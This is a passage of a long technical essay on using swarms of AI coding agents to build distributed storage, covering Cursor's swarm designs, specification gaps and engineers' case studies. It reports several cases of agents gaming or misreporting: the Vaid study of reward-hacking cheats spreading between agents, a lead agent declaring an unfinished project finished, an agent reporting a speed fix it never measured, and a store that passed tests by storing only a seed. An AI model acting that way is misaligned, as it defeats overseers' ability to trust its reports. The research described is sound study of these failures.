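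Second, the output isn't repeatable. When gotree prints the wrong thing, the agent can rerun the command, see the same error and check whether a change removes it. But a bug in the store might appear only once in 10,000 runs. If the agent makes a change that doesn't fix the bug and then runs the test 1,000 times, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that every run passes. The agent may take these passes as evidence of a fix, though they are almost none. Making such failures repeatable requires a test system that controls the timing of messages and crashes.

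Third, there may be no oracle, meaning no reference for the correct output. GCC could be used to find faulty files because one kernel could combine its output with that of the agents' compiler. A team copying an existing store could similarly compare the two stores' answers, which would work well for one client sending one request at a time. But when requests overlap, two correct stores can give different answers, so a test that requires identical output can report a false error. A fair test has to check whether any allowed order of operations explains the answers, and ten overlapping operations have 3,628,800 possible orders.

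The existing store can also be wrong. If agents had used etcd as their oracle in 2014, a faithful copy would have reproduced etcd's stale reads. A new service has no original to copy, so its builders need to decide what counts as a correct answer before agents can test for it.

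## Dividing one project among hundreds of agents

The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's compiler had no leader and used lock files to claim tasks. Cursor began with a similar arrangement and gave it up. Lin's January 2026 post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes agents of equal rank that coordinated through one shared file. An agent would lock the file, check what the others were doing, claim a task and release the lock. But agents held the lock too long, did not release it, failed while holding it or edited the file without it. Even when locking worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because most were waiting.

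Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its write failed if another agent had changed the file since it was read. This was more robust, but no agent was responsible for the whole project, so agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts. If they had been building the nine-machine store, they might have tidied the code that reads requests without taking on shard moves. Carlini's agents may have avoided this problem because hundreds of failing tests gave each of them a definite task.

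### From a goal to merged code

Cursor tried two more designs before finding one that lasted. The first had a planner, an executor that supervised the workers, and a judge that decided whether to start another round. Each round had to wait for its slowest worker. The second gave one lead agent all the planning, supervising, reviewing and merging. That agent slept at random, did the workers' jobs itself, and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

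Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the design that replaced them. For the nine-machine store, it would work roughly like this:

1. A root planner reads the instructions and the current code and splits the goal into parts, such as elections, the disk format and the shard controller. It writes no code.
2. If a part is still too large, the root planner gives it to a subplanner, which takes full responsibility for it and can divide it again. The shard controller might become freezing a shard, copying it, and recovering from a controller crash.
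3. A worker takes one small task and completes it in its own copy of the code. It doesn't communicate with other workers.
4. The worker merges its changes into the shared code and sends its planner a report of what it did, what it found and what worries it.
5. The planner reads the report and the latest code, then issues more tasks.

At first, an integrator agent checked and merged everyone's work. With hundreds of workers, changes had to wait in a queue for the integrator, so Cursor removed it. In the July 2026 version of the swarm, reviewers get different information. One might see everything a worker did, another only the result, and another only the codebase. Some also run on different models. Lin argues that reviewers who see different things miss different mistakes, so several together catch more than the best one would alone. Agents also maintain a short guide to surprises they have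 run into, and every new agent receives the guide's index page when it starts.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be correct before merging. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole swarm while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote one another's work. Lin reports that when some errors were allowed, the error rate stayed small and steady, and suggests a final cleanup before each release. This is reasonable for compile errors, which the next agent to build the program will see. But a bug that loses a write during a leader election produces no compile error, so it could still be there at the final cleanup.

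### The browser

Cursor's first large demonstration was a web browser called FastRender. Over about a week in January 2026, agents wrote more than a million lines of code for it. Lin told the blogger Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with around 300 on each machine.

When Cursor announced the project, outsiders noticed that its automatic checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison (2026) used them to build a working browser, as described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's. Pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus icon near Google's search button. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) adds that one agent had switched JavaScript off because the part that runs it was unfinished. Agents had also used outside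 libraries for work that Lin had wanted them to do themselves, which Lin blamed on the agents' instructions not covering the use of libraries.

Experts were harsher about the design. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, quotes Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the browser engine Servo, who called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" that could never support a real-world engine. Cursor never intended people to use the browser, so his criticism is mainly evidence of what swarms do with a loose specification. Lin acknowledges that the first version's architecture could not grow into a full browser and attributes this to the original instructions. Agents also neglected speed until Cursor demanded it, and they didn't always notice when their code leaked memory or deadlocked, with parts of the program waiting for one another forever. A storage service would be vulnerable to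 both leaks and deadlocks.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

Cursor's July 2026 rebuild of SQLite was a better test because the swarm had a precise specification, SQLite's 835-page manual. Cursor told the swarm to implement the whole manual in Rust, without access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the program itself or the internet.

The held-out suite was sqllogictest, which contains millions of database queries with known answers. After each run, engineers also read the code to look for cheating and to check that the agents hadn't neglected parts of the manual that the suite doesn't cover. The new swarm was ahead of the old one after four hours and later passed the entire suite with all four combinations of models. With Grok 4.5, the new swarm reached 80% in four hours, whereas Cursor had to pause the old one less than two hours in. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old swarm reached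 97% with 19,013 lines of code, and the new one reached 100% with 4,645.

| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large project need the strongest model, mostly the initial division of the work and the main design decisions. The workers cost $9,373 when they ran on GPT-5.5 and $411 when they ran on Composer 2.5 under an Opus 4.8 planner. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the run with the Opus planner used 2.6 billion. Across the whole run, this difference in tokens explains more of the difference in cost than the average price per token does. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* therefore seems to go too far in attributing the gap in worker costs almost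 entirely to the models' prices.

A better planner didn't guarantee a cheaper project either. Planning with Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but Fable 5's workers used several times as many tokens. Cursor gives only one cost for each combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Cursor had also hoped to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model went into runaway spirals under prompts that worked for the others.

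SQLite's *About Sqllogictest* explains that this suite checks only whether answers are correct. It does not test speed, disk and memory use, transactions, or simultaneous use by several clients. Every test script starts with an empty database, so an engine that kept all its data in memory and lost it in a power cut could probably pass. SQLite's developers use separate "anomaly tests" to check what happens when something goes wrong. Cursor's perfect score therefore shows that a swarm can turn a long, precise description into a program that gives the right answers, but it provides little evidence about durability or overlapping requests, which cause most of the difficulty in the nine-machine store.

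### What goes wrong at high speed

With Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in its first two hours, while the new one made about 970. Most of the old swarm's commits were wasted effort. It had accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts when Cursor paused it, compared with fewer than 1,000 in four hours for the new swarm. The new swarm's advantage came from avoiding unnecessary work. Cursor built it a version control system that has handled about 1,000 commits per second, but that speed probably contributed little because the run made so few commits.

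The most serious mistake, which Cursor calls split-brain design, was two planners building the same thing without knowing about each other. The old run produced 54 packages, three of them for SQL, while the new run ended with nine. To fix the problem, Cursor changed the prompts to require planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question.

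Planners that do know about each other can still disagree and keep reversing each other's changes. Cursor has them record decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to its document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references lead to the code that has to change.

Workers handled merge conflicts badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts for them. Many conflicts came from files that many agents edited and that kept growing because no agent was responsible for their size. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file and caused 7,771 conflicts. Workers can now report a bloated file, and the system then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up. In the new run, the most contested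 file had 47 conflicts.

Agents were also too reluctant to change core code, a habit that Lin thinks they learned from working in people's codebases. Cursor now lets agents break core code deliberately if they leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then stops compiling, and each agent that gets an error finds the comment and updates its own part.

Much of this relies on the compiler to detect when two pieces of code are incompatible, but a distributed service can have incompatibilities that a compiler can't detect. Suppose one worker lengthens the leader's lease in the nine-machine store, and another has written the election code assuming that leases are short. Both changes compile and merge cleanly, but together they could let two leaders answer reads. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tests for this general kind of failure by running hidden tests on changes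 that agents made separately and that merged without a conflict.

### The price of coordination

Small swarms also spend effort on coordination. In February 2026, kiankyars (2026) had six agents build an SQLite-like database in Rust, using two each of Claude, Codex and Gemini. Of the project's 154 commits, 84 (55%) did nothing except claim tasks, release them or clean up abandoned locks. Coordination probably took a smaller share of the effort, since claiming a task takes much less work than completing one. The larger problem, according to the builder, was duplicated code. An agent assigned to remove it ran only once, at the end, and stopped partway through. The finished database had about 19,000 lines and passed 64 queries from sqllogictest, failing most of the others because it didn't support their syntax.

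Coordination also fails in everyday use. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of real changes and found that 19.8% of parallel changes from the same kind of agent conflicted. About 42% of the conflict signals concerned whether a file should exist.

Better records can reduce duplicated work. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, gave agents a shared log of which agent had claimed which task. Each agent kept its own copy, and the copies eventually matched without losing any entries. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. Agents of equal rank may therefore be able to share a task list, even though Cursor's shared file failed. A more reliable list might have prevented Cursor's lost updates and waiting, though not its agents' reluctance to take on hard tasks.

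### One agent or many

A swarm may succeed only because it has a larger budget, so the fair comparison is with one agent on the same budget. Early results favored the single agent. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same codebase. The agents worked in separate copies and could message each other. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

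Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise success rates. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code, as when two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use. However, CooperBench's chosen features were likely to conflict, and its agents had no planner to keep them apart. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that catches conflicts as soon as an agent tries to write. The system nearly or fully completed 7 of 16 projects when limited to two agents, and 10 when limited to eight.

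Newer models also coordinate differently. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that were merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their changes while working on shared code. Identical agents also tend to make the same choices. In one trial, 18 of 30 gave their code branch the same name. All the games were bad, even those from swarms that merged most of their changes.

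By the second half of 2026, using several agents usually improved results slightly instead of worsening them, but it took many more tokens. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without the ability to start subagents. The effect on the share of tasks solved ranged from a loss of 11.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.3, and the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. In one failure, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it assigned the tool's commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming that they had two hours. Time ran out before it could combine or test their work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

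*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) has the best comparison so far between subagents and a single agent, because it compares their scores at equal time and equal cost. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well.

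The researchers also tested Lin's claim that swarms benefit more from dividing up context than from working in parallel. On three hard tasks, with up to 20 hours of agent time, they compared an agent that kept one long conversation with a series of agents that each started a new conversation and took over the existing code. The fresh agents made faster early progress every time, even though they worked one at a time. This partly supports Lin's claim, but fresh context accounted for only some of the benefit. Subagents also wrote more modular code and checked their work more.

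Of these, checking was the easiest to reproduce without a swarm. On one hard task, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with subagents. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent to examine the original program thoroughly first, raised its score without subagents to 75%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points. Newer models evidently provide on their own some of the benefit that used to come from swarms.

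These results are evidence against coordination being the main bottleneck for programs that one agent can build in a few hours. It could more plausibly be the main bottleneck on longer projects. In the extended runs, the group overtook the single agent late, even at equal cost, except when the group's code broke. The group did especially well where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. The nine-machine store would probably be one of these longer projects, but none of these experiments involved a distributed service.

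### Cheating that spreads

Agents that build on one another's work can also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to write special code for the tests and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% when they saw only honest work.

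An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. They also seem to treat acceptance as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Warnings from honest agents worked better before anyone had marked a cheat as accepted, when 20% of warned agents cheated, than afterward, when 82% did.

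Vaid then planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbors. Within three more rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved to a second problem, none cheated.

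Most of the experiments used one small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a planted cheat. Behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every problem also contained a test that no honest program could pass, and such tests should be less common in real projects.

It may not be rare in a storage project, though. A fault test for the nine-machine store could easily contain a timing assumption that a correct store sometimes violates. If one agent passes the test by adding a special case and the swarm merges the change, every other agent can then see an accepted cheat in the shared codebase. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Cursor could do this for SQLite because a large independent test suite already existed, but someone would have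 to write one for a new storage service.

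## What a written specification leaves out

Cursor's swarm had SQLite's manual to work from, but nobody has written one for the nine-machine store. Its builders would have to write their own specification, a statement of what the system must do. They could use ordinary prose, precise rules of behavior, or mathematics.

### Three ways to specify a put

The written requirements for a key-value store might be two sentences long: clients can put a value under a key and get it back, and the store keeps working if one machine in a group crashes.

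A behavioral specification sets out what each operation needs and what it guarantees. For a put, it might contain these rules:

- Before the put, the group serves the key's shard, and the shard isn't frozen.
- If the client receives "ok", a majority of the group has the value on disk. If it receives "wrong group", nothing has changed.
- At every moment, at most one group accepts writes to a shard.

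People write such rules in structured prose or in a dedicated notation such as Allium. A formal specification expresses them in mathematics, so a computer can check that a program, or a model of it, follows them in every case. Herlihy and Wing's definition of linearizability is an example.

Greater precision removes ambiguity, but it doesn't supply what the writer forgot.

| | Prose | Behavioral rules | Linearizability |
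|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | "Keeps working" could mean an answer in 10 milliseconds or in a minute. | Each reply has a meaning but no deadline. | A store that never replies complies. |
| Retries | No mention | The rules cover one put, but not the same put sent twice. | The answer depends on whether a resent put is a new operation. |
| Memory headroom | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Partial failure | A store that accepts only reads might still count as working. | If the controller crashes, a shard may stay frozen forever. | A write that got no reply may or may not have happened. |

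Because of the specification's gap about memory, replication could fail to keep the service running. The three replicas hold the same data, so on identical machines they may all run out of memory at about the same time, and the group tolerates only one crash.

Retries are a subtler case. Suppose client 1 puts 1 under x, but the confirmation gets lost. Client 2 reads 1, changes it to 2 and receives confirmation. Client 1's software then resends its put, and client 2 reads 1 again. This history is linearizable if the resent put counts as a new operation, but not if it counts as the same one, because one put can't take effect both before and after client 2's write. Someone has to decide how the store will treat a resent put. The stricter promise, that it counts as the same operation, requires an identifier on every request so that the store can recognize a repeat.

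Any kind of specification can include deadlines, identifiers and memory limits, but only if its writer thinks of them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made a key-value store about six times faster and passed every correctness test. The faster store no longer kept clients' values, only a seed, a starting number from which it could regenerate the benchmark's predictable data. The researchers admit that they hadn't thought to require the store to keep whatever clients supply.

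They call this a requirement gap, a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The predictable test data were a model gap, a difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones. A formal proof closes neither gap, because it covers only the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

### Five defects in one build

An agent can also break a requirement that the specification contains. *When Agents Implement Systems* (Madduru, 2026) describes a Claude agent that built a data system in one long session. The system had a store for a graph (a network of linked items), a search index, a document-processing pipeline and a program that drew the graph. A design document specified the storage technologies, the data layout, the method for matching entities and the search strategy. The agent introduced five defects while writing the code and later fixed them.

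| Defect | How it came to light | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The location of the settings depended on the directory from which the program started. | The program crashed when started in one particular way. | Locate the settings relative to the code. |
| Records had random identifiers, so repeating a run didn't leave the data unchanged. | A later test repeated a run. | Derive identifiers from the input. |
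| Graph queries returned some links without the items at both ends. | The drawing program crashed. | Fetch the missing items. |
| Network calls ran one after another. | A user noticed the delay. | Run several calls at once. |
| Labels filled the screen at some zoom levels. | An automated test compared screenshots. | Remove a faulty minimum size. |

The random identifiers are the most relevant to a storage service. By using them, the agent broke a stated requirement that the pipeline be safe to repeat. The same mistake in the nine-machine store would make the store treat every resent put as new. The slowness was probably a different kind of failure, because the design document, as Madduru describes it, set no time limit.

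Madduru credits the agent with finding the root cause of two defects, the settings and the missing items, from a single symptom each. The agent made a general fix for both instead of patching one spot, but the missing-items defect recurred in a second part of the code before a test covered the rule. For most of the defects, the catalogue doesn't make clear whether the agent or a person first noticed the symptom. A person found that the drawing program fetched and redrew everything at each click, a further problem that isn't in the catalogue.

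The agent's fix for the slowness is more worrying than the defect. Processing a document in 18 parts had taken 242 seconds. The agent made the calls run in parallel, tested the change on a smaller document and reported that the fix worked, but it never timed the original document again.

The study covers one session with one agent, and Madduru makes no claim about how common such defects are. The catalogue comes from records of the session, not a planned test, so it omits any defect that nobody noticed. The study also doesn't name the version of Claude. The system had no replicas to keep in agreement.

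### A specification that agents share

A more demanding approach is to write down the rules for every part of a system and make all the agents work from them. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) did this for operating systems, using a shared document with two parts. The Plan lists the goals, what must not change, the files that agents may edit and the tests for completion. The Specification describes how each module behaves: the state before and after each operation, what the module needs from other modules and guarantees to them, and its locking rules. The Specification is written in structured prose, so a computer can't prove that code satisfies it.

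One agent drafts the document and a second writes and tests the code. A third reviews the result, and a fourth updates the document when the reviewer or a developer finds a gap.

The writer can choose how much of the design to specify. The basic rules for allocating memory, for example, allow a single list of free pages, which makes processors wait for one another. If speed matters, the writer can require a separate list for each processor.

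In the first test, agents rebuilt xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. They turned about 8,000 lines of specification into about 13,000 lines of C in 259 modules. The system started and passed all 70 functional tests. The agents later changed the specification to add a graphical interface and optimizations that made one workload up to 4.41 times faster.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the structured specification with a prose description of each module, given either alone or with the source code of the modules it depended on. With the structured version, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus got every module right, and a smaller Qwen model got 90.3% right. All three did worse with either form of the prose description. But GPT-5.4 judged the results, including its own. An agent had also derived the specification from xv6's code, with corrections from a developer, and turning such a description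 back into code is easier than designing a new system.

The second test used 11 recent bug fixes from the Linux kernel. Given the same task descriptions and the same model, GPT-5.5, OSFoundry completed nine and OpenAI's Codex five. OSFoundry completed every task that Codex did, plus four more, but if the two systems were equally good, four such differences would all favor the same system one time in eight. OSFoundry also had a reviewer and a library of kernel knowledge, so the specification may not explain the whole difference. The specification clearly helped on one task, which was to correct the reported position of an error. Codex also changed the error's type, which OSFoundry's Plan had listed among the things to preserve.

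Both of OSFoundry's failures began with a gap in the specification. In the file system task, the agents wrote a specification that let a name start anywhere inside its record, but the name had to start immediately after the header. The other task was to replace a table while other code read and updated it. The Plan required the replacement to finish, but the Specification lacked the locking rules that would keep the old table available until its readers were done. Moving a shard in the nine-machine store poses a similar problem. The reviewing agent worked from the same document as the agent that wrote the code, so it was unlikely to notice what was missing.

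### What agents do with gaps

*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, November 2025) tested agents on rebuilding 50 Python projects from written requirements. The best setup, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 53.5% of the requirements. In a sample of 1,000 unmet requirements, the agents had overlooked 27.9% and misunderstood 22.2%. Adding an agent that first wrote a design document reduced the score to 32.8%. Zeng and colleagues think that the developing agent relied on the design, including its mistakes, over the original requirements.

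Newer benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores don't form a trend with that one. By autumn 2026, the best agents could meet most individual requirements but often failed to meet all of them. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 93.2% of the more detailed checks on 47 game-building tasks, but fully succeeded on only 55.3%. Mature company codebases were harder. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completely delivered 14.0% of 43 tasks with written product requirements. In *Take It From Here* (2026), where agents had to take over existing projects, none of the six configurations correctly worked out all the current requirements. A storage service that meets most of its requirements may still lose data if durability is one it misses.

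Agents also handle some gaps much worse than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed parts of task descriptions or made them unclear. Agents mostly left the task unfinished, without breaking any rules, when the goal was unclear or missing, but they tended to finish when the gap was in a constraint. Of the runs finished despite a gap in a constraint, 77.5% violated what the task's author had intended, compared with 5.6% of those finished despite a gap in the goal. Surviving a crash and staying within a memory limit are both constraints, so an agent might build the whole store without asking about either. According to *TestJack* (2026), even an agent that recognizes an unwritten requirement may skip it, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behavior.

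How much would better information help? Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, turned 100 paid freelance jobs into tasks with incomplete requests. Agents could question a simulated client before they started coding. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the tasks. The researchers also varied what two weaker models knew:

| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
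|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Missing information accounted for most of the failures. Luna failed 94 tasks when it asked no questions and 25 when it had complete requirements. The strongest models might have solved some of those 25, but Li and colleagues didn't give them complete requirements.

How a specification presents information also matters. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a full requirements document with a vague request followed by all the available answers to questions about it. Four of the six models did better with the full document. However, *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) compared specifications of about 1,597 and 193 lines for the same job and found that the longer one did not consistently lead to better programs.

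### Could a specification be complete?

In the experiment behind Luna's results, a "complete" specification meant one sufficient to pass a fixed set of tests, so the results may not show that a complete specification would remove most of the difficulty of building the store. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a text precise enough to produce a working program reliably must settle the same choices as the program, and so turns into code or something that takes as much work.

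Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI tool for managing coding agents. Its specification is supposedly enough for other agents to rebuild it. Under the specification's retry rule, the program waits 10 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds after the nth failed attempt, up to a default limit of five minutes. That rule is essentially a line of code, and other passages list database fields or give whole procedures in pseudocode. Although the document is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own program, the version Claude Code built from it had several bugs. Even after fixes, that version made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

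One failed build doesn't show whether the document or the agent was at fault. OSFoundry is better evidence for the objection, since it has about six lines of specification for every ten lines of C. But the objection applies more to some parts of a specification than to others. Linearizability takes a few lines to define, while Ongaro and Ousterhout's implementation of Raft takes about 2,000. A specification can be short where it permits many different programs, but it grows when it has to settle particular choices, such as timeouts and retries.

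Those choices can also conflict. Suppose the rules for a put also require an answer within one second. A stores the write and sends it to B and C, but the network fails before either replies. A can't correctly return "ok", because a majority may not have the value, and it can't report that nothing has changed. No implementation can satisfy the rules until someone adds a third answer, "unknown", and decides what clients should do with it.

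Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the specification of a system in a changing world is complete. People recognize some of their requirements only when a program violates them, and they change their minds as they use it. They also can't list every condition the program will encounter. The researchers allow exceptions for narrow problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Its output must be (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 possible input pairs, which specifies the arithmetic but not the circuit's speed or power use.

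Human programmers have never had complete specifications either. As *The Specification Spectrum* points out, they routinely rely on other people's libraries after reading little more than a short description. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) recommends a moderately detailed specification for most work, with some structure, concrete examples and enough automated tests that reviewers don't have to guess. Tests take effort to write, but they check the same condition every time.

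The main reply to Gonzalez is that agents can write much of the specification. OSFoundry's agent drafted the specification of xv6 and asked a developer about the unclear points. In the freelance tasks, asking questions gave Luna 62% of the improvement that complete requirements would have brought. In the Linux test, the agent wrote each specification in one pass without asking anyone, and both failures came from rules it had missed.

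This reply deals with the labor better than with the missing knowledge. The agent could read xv6's code, and the simulated clients answered from complete requirements. But the builders of a new store may never have considered how long a shard can stay frozen after the controller crashes. An agent that asks them is still useful, because the question is probably easier to answer than to think of. If neither thinks of it, the code will still behave in some way, which the builders may discover only when a controller crashes.

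## Distributed databases that people have built with agents

Three engineers have described in detail how they directed agents to build systems like the nine-machine store. All three knew distributed systems well and chose to write about a project that had gone well, so their accounts show what is possible but not how often such projects fail. None reports real customer traffic. Companies have since used agents to build larger systems, including one in daily use.

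### HoloStore's four versions

HoloStore, which kellabyte built with Codex, uses Accord, a consensus protocol from the database Cassandra. Raft puts every write into one leader's log. Accord instead tracks which operations conflict, so writes to different keys can often commit quickly and only conflicting ones need extra coordination. kellabyte knew of no implementation of Accord outside Cassandra, so Codex's training data probably contained less code for Accord than for Raft.

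The work took about three weeks of evenings and went through four versions:

1. The first took one night. It had Accord, support for the commands of the popular store Redis, and a couple of linearizability tests. It kept all data in memory, every machine held every key, and the list of machines couldn't change after startup.
2. The second saved data to disk and kept a simple log for recovery.
3. The third improved recovery and added tests for crashes and corrupted files.
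4. The fourth let machines join and leave, and let shards split and move. This took three or four days.

kellabyte doesn't say which of the "feature complete" versions turned out to be prototypes, but the first shows how large the gap could be. It could answer reads and writes correctly in a demonstration, yet a power cut to the whole cluster would have erased everything.

The fourth version covered the part that both attempts with Claude Code had failed at, and kellabyte credits the tests for the difference. The tests used Porcupine, which checks whether a record of requests and replies is linearizable. The suite grew to include a slow replica, many clients using one key, a crash during a write, and a shard splitting by itself. Codex could also add logs and traces to find out why a test failed.

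kellabyte reviewed a design document before each new piece of work. Whenever Codex proposed a fix for a concurrency or speed problem, kellabyte asked how it compared with the approach in established systems such as CockroachDB and etcd. This was a sensible habit for someone who couldn't read Rust, but it wasn't an independent check, since Codex also described the other systems.

Codex then used an existing query engine, Apache DataFusion, to build HoloFusion, a layer that lets users query HoloStore in SQL. Thirty days after the project began, the database could answer SQL queries and move rows between machines as it grew. kellabyte calls the SQL support minimal, expects bugs and doesn't consider the system mature. The post doesn't include how long the tests ran, and short tests may miss rare bugs.

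### A Paxos engine with contracts

*Learnings from 100K Lines of Rust with AI* (Huang, 2025) describes a larger project with a narrower purpose. Cheng Huang set out to match Azure's Replicated State Library, which handles replication for most major Azure services. The new engine uses multi-Paxos, a version of Paxos that lets machines agree on a whole log of operations. It elects leaders, copies the log, saves snapshots and changes the group's membership. It would still need the keys, the shards and the controller to become the nine-machine store.

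The project took about three months, and Claude Code and Codex did most of the coding. The codebase reached 130,000 lines of Rust, but more than 65% were tests, which leaves at most about 45,000 lines for the engine. Some of the more than 1,300 tests ran several replicas and injected failures.

Huang's main safeguard was the code contract, a statement of what must be true before a function runs, after it finishes, or at all times. During tests, the program checks each contract and stops if one is false. Production builds can leave the checks out to save time.

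To see why this helps, suppose three servers, A, B and C, are deciding one log entry. Paxos gives each proposal a ballot number, which works somewhat like a term number in Raft.

1. The leader with ballot 3 proposes the value 1. B accepts, but the messages to A and C are late.
2. A new leader with ballot 5 asks A and C to promise to ignore lower ballots. Both promise, and neither has accepted a value yet.
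3. The late message from ballot 3 reaches A, which wrongly accepts it. A and B now hold 1, so the old leader reports success.
4. The new leader proposes 2. A and C accept, so the new leader reports success as well.

Two clients have now received confirmation of different values for the same entry. A contract could require a replica to accept a proposal only if the proposal's ballot is at least as high as any the replica has promised. The test would then stop at step 3, whereas a test that checked only clients' results would detect the bug only if step 4 also happened.

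The function that handles such proposals in Huang's engine has 16 contracts. Huang thought Claude Opus 4.1 wrote good contracts and GPT-5 wrote excellent ones, and reviewed and refined them. The agents then wrote tests for each contract, including tests that feed a function many random inputs. One AI-written contract exposed a subtle violation of Paxos's safety rules, which Huang says could have left replicas inconsistent in production.

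This is good evidence that agents can help find the kind of bug that makes consensus difficult. But the agents wrote both the code and the contracts, so both could contain the same misunderstanding unless Huang noticed it. Contracts also check only the situations that the tests produce. After an earlier experiment, Huang argued in *implementing Paxos in Rust with ChatGPT* (2023) that AI-written code would need formal methods to deal with its deeper bugs.

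People also supplied much of the design. The project began with a document by Jay Lorch of Microsoft Research that greatly simplified the parts of multi-Paxos. For each feature, Huang spent the most time on short descriptions of what users needed and how to tell whether they had it, and had an agent ask questions about these descriptions. One question was where in the log a new membership list should take effect. The agent recommended immediately after the old list's last entry. Another option, letting both lists share that entry, could have allowed two different majorities to decide it, much like the mistake of replacing C with D all at once.

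Huang reports no production use. The engine still lacked support for hardware that lets one machine read another's memory directly, which was one of three planned improvements over Azure's library. Its speed figures come from a single laptop, where messages don't cross a real network.

### Fifty minutes of coding and a missing connection

Henry Garner, chief technology officer of the software company JUXT, started from a much longer specification. His *From specification to stress test* (2026) describes a system that tracks stock moving between warehouses. Several instances process every event independently and compare results before publishing, which can reveal a machine that has silently corrupted its data. By default, two matching results are enough to publish. Garner acknowledges in the specification that this detects faulty results but is weaker than classical protocols in which correct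 machines outvote faulty ones.

Over several hours of conversation, Garner and Claude wrote a 3,000-line specification in Allium, the notation JUXT is developing for behavioral rules. It covered retries and memory, which the short requirements for the nine-machine store left out. Each request carries an identifier, and the system ignores repeats for a set time, after which a resent request counts as new. At 10,000 events per second and a limit of five minutes, the system has to remember 10,000 × 300 = 3 million identifiers, a figure the specification includes as guidance for the agent.

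Garner then gave Claude Code a three-sentence prompt and left it to work. After 50 minutes, it had written 4,749 lines of Kotlin, and 103 unit tests passed. In another 90 minutes, it added recovery, a client interface and a connection to Kafka, an established event-streaming system. Garner didn't meaningfully review the code.

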